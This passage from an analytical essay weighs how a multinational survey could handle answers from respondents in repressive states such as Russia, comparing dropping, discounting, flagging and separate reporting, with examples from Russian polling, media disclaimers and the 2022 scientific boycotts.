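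But those three figures add up to 82%, so the 94% includes another 18% who gave a different answer or none. Some of them may have avoided the question because blaming Russia was dangerous. Asked whether people like themselves were responsible, 11% said yes and another 25% said they were to some extent. UNIAN includes those figures further down, but a reader who saw only the headline wouldn't know that more than a third of respondents had accepted some responsibility. A Ukrainian news agency has good reason to be angry about the rest. Still, Kostrov (2022) worried about this kind of use in *Moscow war diary. Part 4*. Two weeks into the invasion, he asked from Moscow whether polls would become "incriminating evidence" against Russia.

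### The likely message of each choice

The table shows how each audience might interpret a project's decision. Claims in italics have some support from the Russian dispute or the two experiments, and the rest are guesses.

| Choice | Dissidents | Their government | Other respondents | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Outsiders don't want our answers | *Nobody can use this survey to challenge our polls* | Our answers now count for more | The world agrees more than it really does |
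| Discounting | Our word is worth less than a foreigner's | The project is prejudiced against our people | Our answers count for somewhat more | Probably nothing, unless they read the methods |
| Flagging | Outsiders know that speaking is risky | Foreigners are insulting our citizens | Our own answers may need a warning too | The figure may be wrong |
| Separate reporting | *Some of our compatriots openly agree with us* | *We can quote a favourable national figure* | We can see how other countries differ from us | Closed societies change the result by this much |
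| Full inclusion, with only an average published | We can't tell what our compatriots said | The world's verdict includes our people | Everyone's answer counts equally | *The answers show what people really think* |

Dropping respondents' answers closely resembles the scientific boycotts of 2022, when the *Journal of Molecular Structure* stopped considering papers from Russian institutions, while *Nature* continued to consider them. Thousands of Russian scientists had signed an open letter against the invasion, but a ban based on where people worked treated them the same as colleagues who supported the invasion. Dropping survey answers puts no obvious pressure on anyone, whereas the boycott was meant to put pressure on Russian institutions.

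Discounting is probably the least noticeable choice and the hardest to explain to the people it affects. A project could tell Iranians that it left them out for their safety, but safety would hardly explain giving each Iranian's answers half the weight of a Canadian's. If the project has a better justification, such as uncertainty about whether the answers are sincere, it should publish that next to the weights. Otherwise the government could easily portray the project as hostile to the whole nation.

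Flagging already happens in independent Russian media. Holod's *Рекордное число россиян выступило за мирные переговоры с Украиной* (2026) reports Levada's finding that a record 67% favoured peace talks, with a disclaimer that people risk criminal prosecution for criticising the war or calling for peace, so many probably won't give their honest opinion. The wording avoids insulting respondents because the reason given for their guardedness is the law rather than dishonesty. The disclaimer also gives readers reason to think that the true share could be higher.

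That risk is real. Yudin told The Insider that the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle had asked people on the street in Moscow about supplying tanks to Ukraine. Several supported it on camera, and criminal cases followed once the footage was on YouTube.

The Insider's *Поддержка войны в России упала до рекордного минимума* gives a different warning, that polls under a dictatorship can't measure opinion accurately but can be used cautiously to track trends. This is sensible if fear stays about the same from one survey to the next. But if Gallyamov is right that fear is fading, the trend reflects changes in candour as well as opinion, and the warning should include that.

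Prominent opponents of the Russian government disagree about whether polls are useful. Evgenia Kara-Murza, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, said that the government uses them to create a "semblance of overwhelming support", and that a truly popular leader wouldn't need mass repression. The opposition politician Schlosberg wrote in *The Veil of Public Opinion* (2018), before the full-scale war, that pollsters' job was to persuade society that the regime was terrific. But Free Russia Foundation uses polling to argue that unconditional support for the war is below 40%, and warns that opponents may refuse to answer out of fear. Its position is closest to flagging, while Minyaylo's is closest to publishing more.

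All of them were talking about Russian political polls, so their remarks don't settle how dissidents would feel about being left out of a foreign survey on AI or having a warning attached to their answers. Well-known activists may also want something different from people who keep their opinions to themselves. A project could show recent emigrants two versions of a results page, one that omits their country and one that includes it with a warning, and ask which they would prefer people at home to see.
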